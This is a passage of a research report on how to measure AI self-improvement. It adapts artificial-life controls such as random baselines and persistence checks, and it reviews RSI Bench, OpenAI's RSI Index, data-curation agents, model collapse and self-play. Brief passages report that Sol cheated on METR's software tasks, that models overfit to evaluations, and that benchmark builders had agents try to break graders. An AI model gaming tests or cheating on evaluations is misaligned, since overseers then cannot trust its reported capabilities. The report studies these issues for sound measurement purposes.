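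Longer runs and higher limits are worth trying first, because they are the simplest changes and have shown that apparent plateaus in both Avida and Geb were false. But where complexity grows only with the logarithm of resources, a better-designed system would help more than a bigger computer. Channon calls faster growth in complexity the grand challenge for this kind of open-ended evolution. Channon thinks the most promising routes are systems that become better at evolving and systems whose individuals combine into new, larger ones, as single cells once did.

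## Applying the same controls to AI development

A laboratory's list of improvements made by its AI resembles the raw activity count of an artificial world. Some changes on the list are useful, some scored well by luck, and some would have appeared however the laboratory searched. Artificial life researchers use a shadow run and a persistence filter to tell these apart, and a laboratory could use similar controls.

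The procedure below is this report's synthesis, not an established method, though researchers already use most of its parts separately. For example, the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, by Wu, Xu and colleagues, compares studies by their independent tests, control of resources, transfer to other settings and results over several rounds.

| Artificial life | AI development |
|---|---|
| Component | A change to how models are built |
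| Evolutionary activity | Continued use of the change in later models |
| Neutral shadow | An equal budget spent on random or unguided proposals |
| Persistence filter | Survival through a rerun, a hidden test, a larger scale and the next model generation |
| Outside help | A record of what people contributed |

### Changes as components

A component should be a change that engineers can switch on or off separately, such as a rule for removing duplicate web pages. A whole training recipe is too large to be a component, because engineers can replace everything in it and keep its name. A change gains one unit of activity for each later model that uses it. Modified versions count as its descendants, so the original rule on duplicates keeps gaining activity if engineers tighten it for the next model.

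Descendants matter because language models can easily produce new things. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua*, language-model agents leave written artefacts for one another. Some settings produced more novelty but shallower lines of descent, a pattern the researchers attributed to noisier generation rather than cultural accumulation.

A useless change can also stay in use, because testing its removal takes time and chips. A laboratory should occasionally train a small model without the change and stop counting it if nothing gets worse. This test has the same weakness as the genotype filter that Dolson and colleagues used, since two changes that do the same job can each look useless if only one is removed.

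### An equal budget for unguided proposals

A laboratory gives its AI a fixed budget for improving the current recipe. As a control, it spends the same budget on proposals made without the AI's guidance, and it puts both groups of proposals through the same tests. The control group's successes show what the laboratory would have gained just by testing many ideas and keeping the best.

Unlike the original shadow, this control undergoes real selection, and it differs from the AI's run only in the source of its proposals. The comparison is meant to show whether the AI's ideas are better than those that selection by the same tests could have produced from random proposals.

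*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) shows how much such a control can matter. In code evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites promising programs to improve their scores. The paper compares an elaborate code-evolution system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, at $20 per problem for each method. The first simple method asked the model for many independent programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, regardless of their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the ranking is uncertain, but the results give little reason to attribute its scores to its more complicated search.

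Independent samples still draw on everything the model knows, so this control tests only the search method. To test the model's knowledge, a laboratory has to leave the model out, for example by choosing settings at random from the permitted range. It would be best to run both. An AI that beats random settings but not its own independent samples has useful knowledge but isn't learning much from its results.

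Budgets that are equal in money can also differ in time. For the same $20, the simple methods took one to three hours per problem and ShinkaEvolve took about ten. The number of attempts matters as well. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested whether five research agents benefited from remembering earlier tasks. On a fixed budget, memory made the agents more efficient on average. But once the researchers controlled for the number of candidate solutions and for timing, only Sonnet 4.6 still had a substantial advantage from memory.

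Channon reset Geb's shadow after every snapshot so that the two populations started from the same point. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) uses a similar design for AI agents. It stops an agent partway through a task and compares its next attempt with and without the experience of its earlier attempts. For each new model, a laboratory could likewise start the AI and the control from the same recipe.

### Four checks on a promising change

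The easiest check is to rerun the test. Gideoni and colleagues studied automated methods for designing scaffolds, programs that decide how to call a language model to solve a problem. These methods chose their best scaffolds using only three noisy evaluations on competition mathematics. When the researchers repeated the evaluations ten times, the scores fell, and ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of being better than one from random sampling. A simple scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer beat all the automated designs on the test questions.

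The next control is a hidden test, which the AI cannot see or tune itself to. The answers should also be missing from its training data. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) took its questions from unpublished conference submissions, so agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the agents' papers.

The third check is to test a change at a larger scale. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million weights and then one with 22 million. Mixup, a technique that trains a model on blends of different images, lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points but raised the larger model's by 0.77. The agent carried its old settings over and rechecked them only when a person prompted it. The larger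 model also had to recognise 100 kinds of image instead of ten, so size may not fully explain the difference. A laboratory should record the conditions under which a change worked and test it again when those conditions change. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also warns that its best ideas at small scale may not transfer to larger scales.

Finally, a change has to keep helping in the next generation of models. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested something close to this with AIDE, a research agent that had revised its own scaffold while running on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers ran the first and last versions of AIDE on that model and two others. On a set of contest problems, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the revised scaffold, while Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original. But on a set of machine-learning competitions, the revision made no clear difference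 to Fable 5, the strongest model there. A change that compensates for a model's weakness may stop helping once later models no longer have that weakness.

### Recording human contributions

For each change, the laboratory should record who chose the problem, who wrote the test, what hints the AI received, when people intervened and who decided to adopt the result.

Small human contributions can have large effects. Gideoni and colleagues had ShinkaEvolve pack 26 circles into a square. With expert hints in its instructions, it reached its previous best result in all three runs, but with minimal instructions it did so in only one of three. On another problem, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that the search covered more possibilities, and all three methods reached 0.3482. The total improvement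 was about twenty times as large, mostly because of the researchers' reformulation.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 proposals from its AI and 100 from a control with the same budget. All the numbers here are invented.

| Stage | AI proposals | Control proposals | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass validation | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Pass a hidden test | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Pass at a larger scale | 6 | 2 | 4 |
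| Still in use two models later | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The laboratory should report 3 extra lasting changes per 100 proposals, together with the counts of 4 for the AI and 1 for the control. The 30 successes at validation include 26 changes that later failed or fell out of use, and the excess of 12 over the control at that stage is four times the final figure. Reporting all 4 lasting changes as the AI's contribution would overstate it, because the control also produced one.

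The ratio instead rises from 1.7:1 at validation to 4:1 at the end. But it rests on only five surviving changes, which are too few to show that the AI is four times as good as chance. If the AI had no advantage, it would still produce at least four of the five about 18% of the time. With 500 proposals in each group and the same rates, the counts would be 20 and 5, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

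An honest report would therefore give the final excess, with its uncertainty, as the main result. The earlier rows still show where proposals fail. If most of the AI's advantage disappeared at the larger scale, for instance, the laboratory would know that its small trials were misleading.

The count doesn't measure the size of each change. One lasting change might halve the cost of training while three others save 1% each, so the laboratory should also measure what each lasting change contributes. A good proposal can also look useless because it was implemented badly. *Continually self-improving AI* reports that its agents could not carry out many promising ideas.

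### RSI Bench

Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, released a benchmark in December 2026 that includes several of these controls. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks in ten areas of AI research and development, from choosing training data to building better evaluators. In each task, an agent receives a working baseline and tries to improve it, with up to 12 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip or the equivalent. It can check its progress on a validation script as often as it likes, but its score comes from a hidden test:

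score = 100 × (submission − baseline) ÷ (best possible result − baseline).

In one task, the baseline solves 11% of the problems. An agent that reaches 74% gains 63 of the remaining 89 percentage points, so it scores 71. Submissions worse than the baseline get negative scores, down to −100, and invalid ones get zero.

Each task had to pass eight gates before it entered the benchmark:

1. Reviewers check that the task leaves room for improvement, has a realistic budget and states what must carry over to the hidden test.
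2. Automated checks cover the format, and a model reviews the task against 43 criteria.
3. A submission that changes nothing must come back invalid.
4. Repeated runs of the baseline measure how much its hidden-test score varies.
5. Agents try to break the grader instead of solving the task.
6. Four leading agents try the task three times each on the real budget.
7. A model reads every trial for rule-breaking.
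8. Two Scale researchers check that the task is clear, still hard and able to separate weaker models from stronger ones.

Thirteen models each made three attempts at every task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4. No model averaged more than 6.2 on the pre-training tasks, which concern the main phase of training.

The hidden test is the benchmark's best control, and the attacks on the grader make it more trustworthy. Every model works within the same limits. The headline score is the average of the three attempts rather than the best, so one lucky attempt can't decide the result. However, because each attempt repeats the agent's whole search, the three attempts show how reliably the agent finds improvements, but not whether a particular winning change would work again.

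Yi and Gosai don't describe a control with random or unguided proposals. The third and fourth gates catch a grader that rewards doing nothing and measure the baseline's noise, but they don't show what trial and error alone would achieve. An agent that tries 50 settings and keeps the best will usually improve on the baseline even if it chose them at random. We can't tell how much of the 29.7 reflects research judgment without running a random search for the same 12 hours.

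They also don't describe any test at a larger scale or in a later model. The benchmark therefore stops at the equivalent of the worked example's hidden test, where the AI's excess was 9, before it fell to 3. People also chose the problems and supplied the baselines and measures of success. This doesn't bias comparisons between models, since all of them get the same help, but even a model with a perfect score would not have been tested on choosing problems.

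The scores are measured against a theoretical best result, such as zero error, which an agent can't always reach. Suppose a pre-training task starts from a prediction error of 3.3, the scale runs to zero, and no method can get below 3.0 because text is partly unpredictable. An agent that made every achievable improvement would score only 9. The low pre-training scores may therefore partly reflect the scale. The overall average also depends on which tasks passed the eighth gate, which favours hard ones, so an average of 29.7 doesn't mean that AI can do 30% of AI research.

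Yi and Gosai hypothesize that recursive self-improvement requires agents to be proficient at these tasks, and conclude that it has not arrived. The scores are good evidence that agents can't yet do such work reliably alone, but weaker evidence against recursion, because people working with mediocre agents could still make each model better at helping with the next. The benchmark is more useful for tracking change. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9, about five points below GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two came out within about a month of each other.

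### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI has an internal measure with a similar name, the "RSI Index". The launch post for the GPT-5.6 models, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives a score of 57.9 for the largest model, Sol, compared with 41.7 for GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes five self-improvement evaluations, and the launch post gives percentage scores for four of them.

| Evaluation | What the model must do | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
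|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | 50.0 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 50.8 |
| KernelGen 1P | Speed up low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3 | 61.1 | 49.2 | 22.4 |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model faster | 2.65 | 9.69 | 14.5 | 1.66 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model in five hours | 38.8 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 29.6 |
| RSI Index | Combined score | 41.7 | 57.9 | 56.3 | 41.9 |

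The fifth evaluation, MLE-Bench Revised, consists of 72 machine-learning competition problems. The index can't be a plain average of the five evaluations, because Luna would then need to score 105% on MLE-Bench Revised. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improvement research, notes that OpenAI has not published the full tasks, the weights or the formula. The weights matter because Luna has a slightly higher index than GPT-5.5 despite doing worse on three of the four listed evaluations.

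Sol's component scores are more informative than its overall index of 57.9. The NanoGPT score is the proportion of training time saved. Sol saved 9.69%, making training about 1.1 times as fast, while the best human solution saved 72.38%, making it 3.6 times as fast. On debugging, Sol solved about two-thirds of a set of problems that had taken experienced researchers hours or days.

OpenAI describes no random control and no check in later models for any of the five evaluations. The lack of a random control is more serious than in RSI Bench because NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite score any result below the baseline as zero. An agent whose changes help by 10 points half the time and hurt by 10 points the other half would average zero on RSI Bench, but 5 on a scale that ignores losses. A blind search could therefore earn a positive score.

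Protection against tuning to the test is also uneven. MLE-Bench Revised lets an agent see its test score up to three times and improve its solution, so the test is not fully hidden. In PostTrainBench Lite, another model checks for cheating and gives zero to any attempt that trained on the test data. Even so, OpenAI found that models working at higher effort sometimes optimised too narrowly for the evaluation. OpenAI's evaluators at METR detected so much cheating by Sol on a separate set of software tasks that they did not consider the resulting measurement robust.

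OpenAI acknowledges that NanoGPT doesn't show an ability to design or run pre-training at the size of its leading models. The company's debugging tasks come from its own research, so they are closer than RSI Bench to work that could help build a successor. But outsiders can't rerun them, and the result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a later model, omit the index.

### Activity statistics on patents

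Researchers have applied activity statistics to human inventions before. Skusa and Bedau (2003) took up the comparison between biological and cultural evolution in *Towards a Comparison of Evolutionary Creativity in Biological and Cultural Evolution*. Buchanan, Packard and Bedau later analysed more than three million American patents from 1976 to 2009 in *Darwinian evolution of culture as reflected in patent records*. They treated each patent as a component that gains activity whenever a later patent cites it.

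Patents in their shadow system appeared and cited other patents at the same rate as in the real system, but the cited patents were chosen at random. The most cited real patents received orders of magnitude more citations than any shadow patent. These real patents mainly concerned inkjet printing, PCR (a method for copying DNA), and stents (tubes that hold blood vessels open).

The researchers also adjusted the value of a citation because, over the period, the number of patents issued each quarter doubled and the average number of citations in each patent tripled. They gave a citation only 25% of its usual weight if both patents belonged to the same company. Inkjet patents then fell in the ranking, because Canon owned most of them and its new patents heavily cited its old ones. But the same three technologies stayed near the top.

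To find inventions that made many other kinds of invention possible, another version of the count gave each citation a weight of 1 + 2ᵈ, where d runs from 0 for patents in the same narrow category to 5 for patents in unrelated fields. A citation from the same category counted as 2, and one from an unrelated field counted as 33. A laboratory could use a similar weighting to find changes that make many different later changes possible, since these are the most likely to speed up further research.

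The patent study is good evidence that citations aren't random, but weaker evidence that the most cited inventions were the most useful. Inventors may cite a patent because it is already famous, and a shadow that gives every patent an equal chance of being cited can't rule this out. AI laboratories might likewise keep a technique because other laboratories use it, which is another reason to test what happens when they remove it.

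### Where the comparison fails

Mutations arise without regard to whether they will help, but researchers and AI systems propose changes for reasons. Random proposals are therefore an easy baseline to beat. Beating them shows only that the AI's proposals are informed, as expected, so a laboratory should also compare its AI with the previous model and with its own researchers. The random baseline is still worth including, because a noisy test can make uninformed proposals look good.

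AI research also has goals, and these change over time. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) treats a society's techniques and problems as evolving together, and criticises models of technology that search a fixed, bounded landscape. AI companies similarly replace benchmarks as models master them. A modification can then drop out of use because the goal changed, even though it still works. To tell this apart from a modification that stopped working, a company has to keep some old tests and run new models on them.

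AI companies also keep buying chips, whereas Geb's world stayed the same size throughout a run. In the worked example, with its invented rates, testing twice as many proposals would raise a company's lasting excess from 3 to 6 even if its AI had not improved. The company should therefore report the excess for a fixed amount of computing, much as Buchanan and colleagues adjusted for the growing number of patents.

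The hardest difference to correct for is that people supply ideas. Language models have learned from decades of published research, so an AI proposal may be a human idea in a new setting. The ancestry of ideas is also less clear than ancestry in biology. Bedau (2013), in *The evolution of technology is Darwinian*, found signs of natural selection in the patent record but described its genealogies as highly tangled. A change to a training recipe may combine a published method, an engineer's correction and a setting found by AI. A record of contributions can show that all three were involved, but it can't divide the credit exactly. Removing one contribution at a time, as Gideoni and colleagues did with their expert hints, gives a better estimate.

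If AI also decides which changes to keep, it could favour its own proposals and keep them for a long time whatever their value. Canon's citations of its own patents inflated those patents' scores in a similar way. Whoever decides what goes into the next model should therefore not know which proposals came from the AI.

The long-run classes carry over least well. Channon used 6,000 snapshots of Geb to judge whether activity would keep growing. A company that released four models a year would need 1,500 years to collect as many. The company can't establish that its development is unbounded, but it can check whether the AI's lasting excess has grown over the last few models.

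## Tracking automation of data curation

A person can write one rule that a program uses to accept or reject billions of web pages. Software already does almost all data curation if we count pages, but this count doesn't include who devised the rule. An observer needs to know how many decisions about data AI makes without people, and whether models trained on the data it selects are better than models trained on randomly selected data.

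### Who does what

Besides collecting, filtering and mixing text, curation includes labelling it, generating new text and inventing practice problems for reinforcement learning.

Reports from two Chinese developers show AI doing much of the work of data curation, following processes that people designed. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using earlier Qwen models to extract text from PDF files and to write trillions of tokens (word fragments) of textbooks, questions and code. Alibaba also used an automated system to label more than 30 trillion tokens by properties such as subject, educational value and safety, and ran trials on small models to help choose the mix of training data. DeepSeek's 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 describes an AI agent that built more than 1,800 practice environments, with tasks and programs to check the answers.

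Agents have also begun to design parts of data curation. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), agents chose data sources for fine-tuning small models and devised ways to rewrite examples and correct wrong answers. It is hard to know how far companies have taken this. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) notes that even developers who release their models' weights rarely describe the training data in detail.

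### Changing only the data

*DataComp-LM* set the pattern for measuring data curation. Participants select training data from a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, or mix in other sources. They then train a model at one of five scales, from about 400 million to 7 billion weights. Each scale fixes the code, model size and compute, so any difference in scores should come from the data. The main score averages 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

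A model with 1.4 billion weights scored 27.5 when trained on text that had passed only standard junk filters. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful raised the score to 28.6, but a much simpler classifier based on words and word pairs raised it to 30.2. Software sorted the documents, but people chose the examples given to the classifier, and that choice had a larger effect. At 7 billion weights, a classifier that favoured text resembling instructions and plain-language explanations led to a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for one that favoured text resembling Wikipedia.

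Small trials predicted large ones fairly well. Across ten curation methods, scores at the smallest scale correlated at 0.84 with scores for models with 7 billion weights. That is enough to weed out poor methods, but not to rank methods that score almost the same.

### Agents that write the recipe

Three projects from 2026 had AI devise a data curation recipe, then tested it with a fixed model. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs that select documents for the main phase of training. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to pick 10,000 examples from 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. *Data Darwinism Part II* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) had AI write and refine instructions for cleaning academic web text.

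| Test | Random or raw data | Best human recipe | AI recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, 125 million weights (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.9484 | 0.9550 | 0.9475 |
| Meng and colleagues, 1.3 billion weights (same measure) | 0.7055 | 0.7124 | 0.7065 |
| Kang and colleagues (average of 8 tests) | 31.9 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Mi and colleagues (average of 18 tests) | 40.17 | 42.42 | 44.13 |

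The selection program in the first two rows beat the human recipes at both sizes, but so did random selection. The program's lead over random selection was tiny in the small model and disappeared at 1.3 billion weights. A second program by the same agents still had a small lead at 897 million weights. Both programs did better than random selection on a set of 22 tasks at the largest size, but not significantly so in statistical terms.

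Random selection was hard to beat because Nvidia had already curated the pool, and because prediction error was measured on a held-out part of that pool, which a random sample resembles. The AI programs reserved a third or half of their selection for random documents. Meng and colleagues chose each program from 600 candidates and compared it with random data, but not with the best of 600 unguided programs, so some of the small model's lead may be luck.

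In the image test, each agent made ten attempts and kept the best, so it should be compared with the best of ten random selections, which scored 32.5. Claude Code, the strongest agent, scored 33.7, and this comparison cuts its lead from 1.8 points to 1.2. Training on 100,000 random examples instead of 10,000 also gave 33.7. The agents could see their scores on the benchmarks that decided the result.

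Claude Code mostly adjusted the proportions of different sources, and only 27% of its attempts tried a new kind of method. When Kang and colleagues required it to adapt a published method in every attempt, the share rose to 67%. With this requirement, the best run scored 34.9, but the average was 34.0 and the worst was 32.6. On RSI Bench, Yi and Gosai likewise found that agents stopped early and tested the wrong ideas.

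The cleaning instructions brought the largest gain. AI models developed them over 30 rounds for each of eight categories of text. Each round, the models looked for faults in sample documents, wrote instructions, tried them on 500 documents and graded a sample of the results. A language model with about 120 billion weights then applied the best instructions to 672 billion tokens. Mi and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights on either the raw or the cleaned text. The lead of the models trained on cleaned text grew from 2.49 points halfway through training to 3.96 at the end.

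However, almost nine-tenths of that gain came from four multiple-choice tests on which the raw-text model did little better than guessing. The cleaned text gave worse results on six of the 18 tests. Cleaning may have helped the model start answering certain kinds of question, rather than making it better overall.

The experiment also did not test human-written instructions applied by the same large model. A weaker set of AI-written instructions scored only 41.20, so the choice of instructions matters, but an expert's instructions might have done as well as the best AI-written ones. The human recipe in the table covers general web text, and Mi and colleagues concede that comparing it with academic text may be unfair. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same results for its own data-curation test, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

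### Lasting gains and faster starts

Random selection also does well in other studies. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model trained on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning scored 69.5, while one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples scored 69.0, a difference within the noise. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared random selection with five methods that choose examples by difficulty, and random selection was often the best.

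Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, offer an explanation. If E(n) is a model's error on the target task after n training examples, a recipe can help in two ways:

- Advancement: the recipe lowers the error that E(n) approaches as n grows without limit.
- Acceleration: the recipe reaches a given error with fewer examples, but random selection eventually catches up.

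Curation can improve a model only if the uncurated data differ from the target in a way that curation can correct. Otherwise, training on all the data already optimises for the target. Wang and colleagues check for such a gap before curating by training one model on uncurated data and comparing its error on that data with its error on the target, after allowing for how hard each text is to predict. In one case with almost no gap, a model trained on equal amounts from seven sources had an error score of 19.71, and five methods for optimising the mixture gave scores between 19.66 and 20.17.

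The vanishing lead of the AI selection programs fits this account. The growing lead of the cleaned text also fits, since raw web pages full of menus and broken formulas look very different from exam questions. An observer should therefore ask for results at several training lengths as well as several model sizes.

### Training on a model's own text

Models can also write training text for their successors, which forms a small self-improvement loop. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The text deteriorated over the generations. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

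This deterioration, known as model collapse, begins with the loss of rare material. If a fact appears in one sentence in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences will miss it about 37% of the time, in which case the next model can't learn it. Chance removes rare genotypes from a neutral shadow in the same way, except that mutation can bring a genotype back.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't usually throw away their real data. They compared replacing the data with adding to it, using a simple statistical model in which the first generation has an error of e:

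- Replacing all data each time: error after n generations = n × e
- Keeping all data and adding to it: error = e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds about 1.65e

After ten generations, the error is 10e with replacement and about 1.55e with accumulation. The error grows slowly with accumulation because each new batch is a smaller share of the total data. Experiments with language models showed the same contrast. Shumailov and colleagues had already found only minor deterioration when they kept 10% of the original data.

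Keeping real data prevents collapse but doesn't improve the model, because the error in the second formula never falls below e. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024), a later theoretical paper, found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from helping. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that checking synthetic data and discarding the bad examples can prevent the damage, even if the checker makes mistakes. A model can improve by training on its own output only if something separates the good examples from the bad ones.

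### Models that invent their own problems

When a model generates its own training puzzles about computer code, running the code can check its answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes short programs and sets itself puzzles about them, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the puzzles became harder during training while the variety of the model's output fell. Variety fell more slowly when the researchers stopped training the part that wrote the puzzles.

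R-Zero (2025) applies the idea to mathematics, where there may be no program to run. Two copies of a model take turns learning, one as questioner and the other as solver. The solver tries each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The questioner earns the highest reward when half of the attempts give that answer, which is meant to find questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. The solver then trains on questions where 30% to 80% of its attempts give the most common answer.

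In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a model with 4 billion weights. They compared it with their own version, R-Quest, using average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Point in the run | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.17 | 46.17 |
| Best of the first five rounds | 49.10 (round 3) | 51.64 |
| Round 10 | 34.60 | 51.92 |

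R-Zero stopped improving after round three, and by round ten its performance was well below where it started. One cause was flawed questions, such as those with missing or contradictory conditions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Among questions that passed the agreement filter, about 28% were valid. A flawed question probably divides the solver's answers, which makes it look like a question of useful difficulty.

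To test this explanation, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions, one with 507 flawed questions and the other with those questions repaired. The model scored 46.54 with the flawed set and 49.91 with the repaired one. This is good evidence that flawed questions harm training, although a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the repairs and may have improved the questions in other ways.

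R-Zero's problems also became less varied. By round five, the five most common types made up 69% of a sample, up from 17% in round one. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it compares wording, so the questioner could reuse a problem by rephrasing it. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "diversity illusion". Artificial life researchers face the same difficulty when harmless mutations create new genotypes. By round ten, the solver's most common answer was right for only about 2% of the valid questions, so the solver was learning mostly from wrong answers.

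R-Quest trains the solver to reject flawed questions and uses a frozen copy of the original model to spot repeated ones. This prevented the collapse, but the best score rose by 5.47 points in the first five rounds and only another 0.28 in the next five, which looks like a plateau. R-Quest also used an outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label the questions that trained the solver to recognise flaws.

Other systems reach their limits at different points:

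- *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents, peaked within about 50 training steps, and further rounds added little or nothing.
- *RemoteZero* (2026), which trains a model to locate things in satellite images, was close to levelling off by round six. In a separate test, it kept improving when researchers repeatedly doubled its supply of queries.
- *MM-Zero* (2026), which works with images, raised its visual mathematics score from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising after five.

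Five rounds are too few to show that *MM-Zero* has avoided a plateau. The *RemoteZero* result suggests that a shortage of material caused its plateau, but the extra queries came from an existing dataset, so the system was not sustaining itself.

Researchers give several explanations for these limits. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) attributes them to questioners that learn to earn rewards by posing needlessly complicated problems. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that the model runs out of information it can learn and then trains mostly on what it already knows. In a study Wen describes, systems normally collapsed when they didn't control what entered their training data or lacked a reliable source of reward. People can provide both safeguards, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human-written examples to R-Zero's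 loop for this purpose.

### Figures to ask for

An observer who wants to know how far a laboratory has automated data curation should ask for:

- The share of data decisions that AI makes without people, weighted by how much each decision changes the finished model. Otherwise, billions of routine choices will hide the few that matter, such as what a filter should look for.
- The gain over random selection at every model size and training length, especially the largest.
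- The number of recipes the AI tried, and the best result from the same number of unguided ones on a hidden test.
- The score after every round of self-generated data, including rounds after the peak, with the share of problems that are valid and the share that are really new.
- All outside help, including human text, labels from stronger models and new sources of problems.

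## Tracking automation of architecture search

By 2016, researchers were using AI to design neural networks, long before language models could run experiments. The designs were good, but random search over the same set of allowed designs later did almost as well, because much of the quality came from how people had restricted that set. Measuring automation at this stage therefore requires separating what AI adds from the human work around it.

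### Space, method and estimate

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, split architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of networks a program may consider. The search method chooses which ones to try. The evaluation method estimates how good each one is, usually with much less training than a finished model gets.

In one standard search space for small language models, the program designs a unit with eight nodes. Each node takes its input from an earlier node or from the unit's own input, and applies one of four operations. That allows 8! × 4⁸ different units, or about 2.6 billion. Fully training one takes half a day on a graphics chip, so researchers use shortcuts. With early stopping, they train many networks briefly, keep the best quarter, train those four times as long, and repeat. With weight sharing, all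 the candidates use one set of weights instead of each training its own. Li and Talwalkar estimate that early stopping takes about nine minutes per network and weight sharing takes 12 seconds.

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) had one neural network write descriptions of others and rewarded it when those networks classified images accurately. They trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. The best had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, compared with 3.46% for the best human design they listed.

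Other researchers used evolution. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017) started from deliberately poor single-layer networks so that the experimenters couldn't rig the result. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) then evolved the first image classifier to surpass human designs. They also found that evolution produced good networks faster than reinforcement learning on the same hardware, though this doesn't show how much better either method is than chance.

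### Random search as the neutral shadow

Random search uses the same space, evaluation method and computing budget, but picks networks at random. It serves as the neutral shadow because its results must come from the space, the training and the number of attempts.

Some leading papers had included a random-search control but tried only one to 24 random networks. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computation as DARTS, a leading search method, used. With early stopping, that was enough to test more than 300 networks on a language task and more than 700 on CIFAR-10. The language scores below are perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about the next word. Lower is better in both columns.

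| Method | Language (perplexity) | CIFAR-10 (% error) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random control | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2.76 |

The better controls removed DARTS's lead on language and cut its lead on images from 0.53 points to 0.09. DARTS may still be slightly better, because a second random search with weight sharing reached only 56.5 on language, and six such searches averaged 2.92% on images. Other methods have beaten random search by wider margins. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), reinforcement learning beat random search by more than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 with the same amount of compute.

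Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used a control closer to the original shadow, since it involved no selection at all. They tested eight search methods on five sets of images. For each pair, they compared the average accuracy of eight networks that the method had found with that of eight random networks from the same space, trained in the same way:

relative improvement = 100 × (accuracy found − random accuracy) ÷ random accuracy.

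The 40 results ranged from −3.44% to +2.87% and averaged about 0.14%. Thirteen were negative, and only one method had a positive result on all five sets. An average random network is also easier to beat than the best of several hundred.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of the accuracy. Training random networks with every available trick instead of none raised their accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than three percentage points, whereas the largest gain from any search method was 0.69. They also trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. Even when they replaced the space's operations with deliberately inefficient ones, the scores shifted by only 0.18 points. The overall layout, which people had designed, mattered more than the details the search chose. A count of automated decisions would not have shown this, because software made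 all the choices within the space.

### Starting from basic mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested how much of this human design they could remove. They started evolution from empty programs and allowed only 65 basic operations, such as multiplying a vector by a number. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. At each step, the search algorithm copied the best of a random handful of programs, randomly changed the copy and removed the oldest program.

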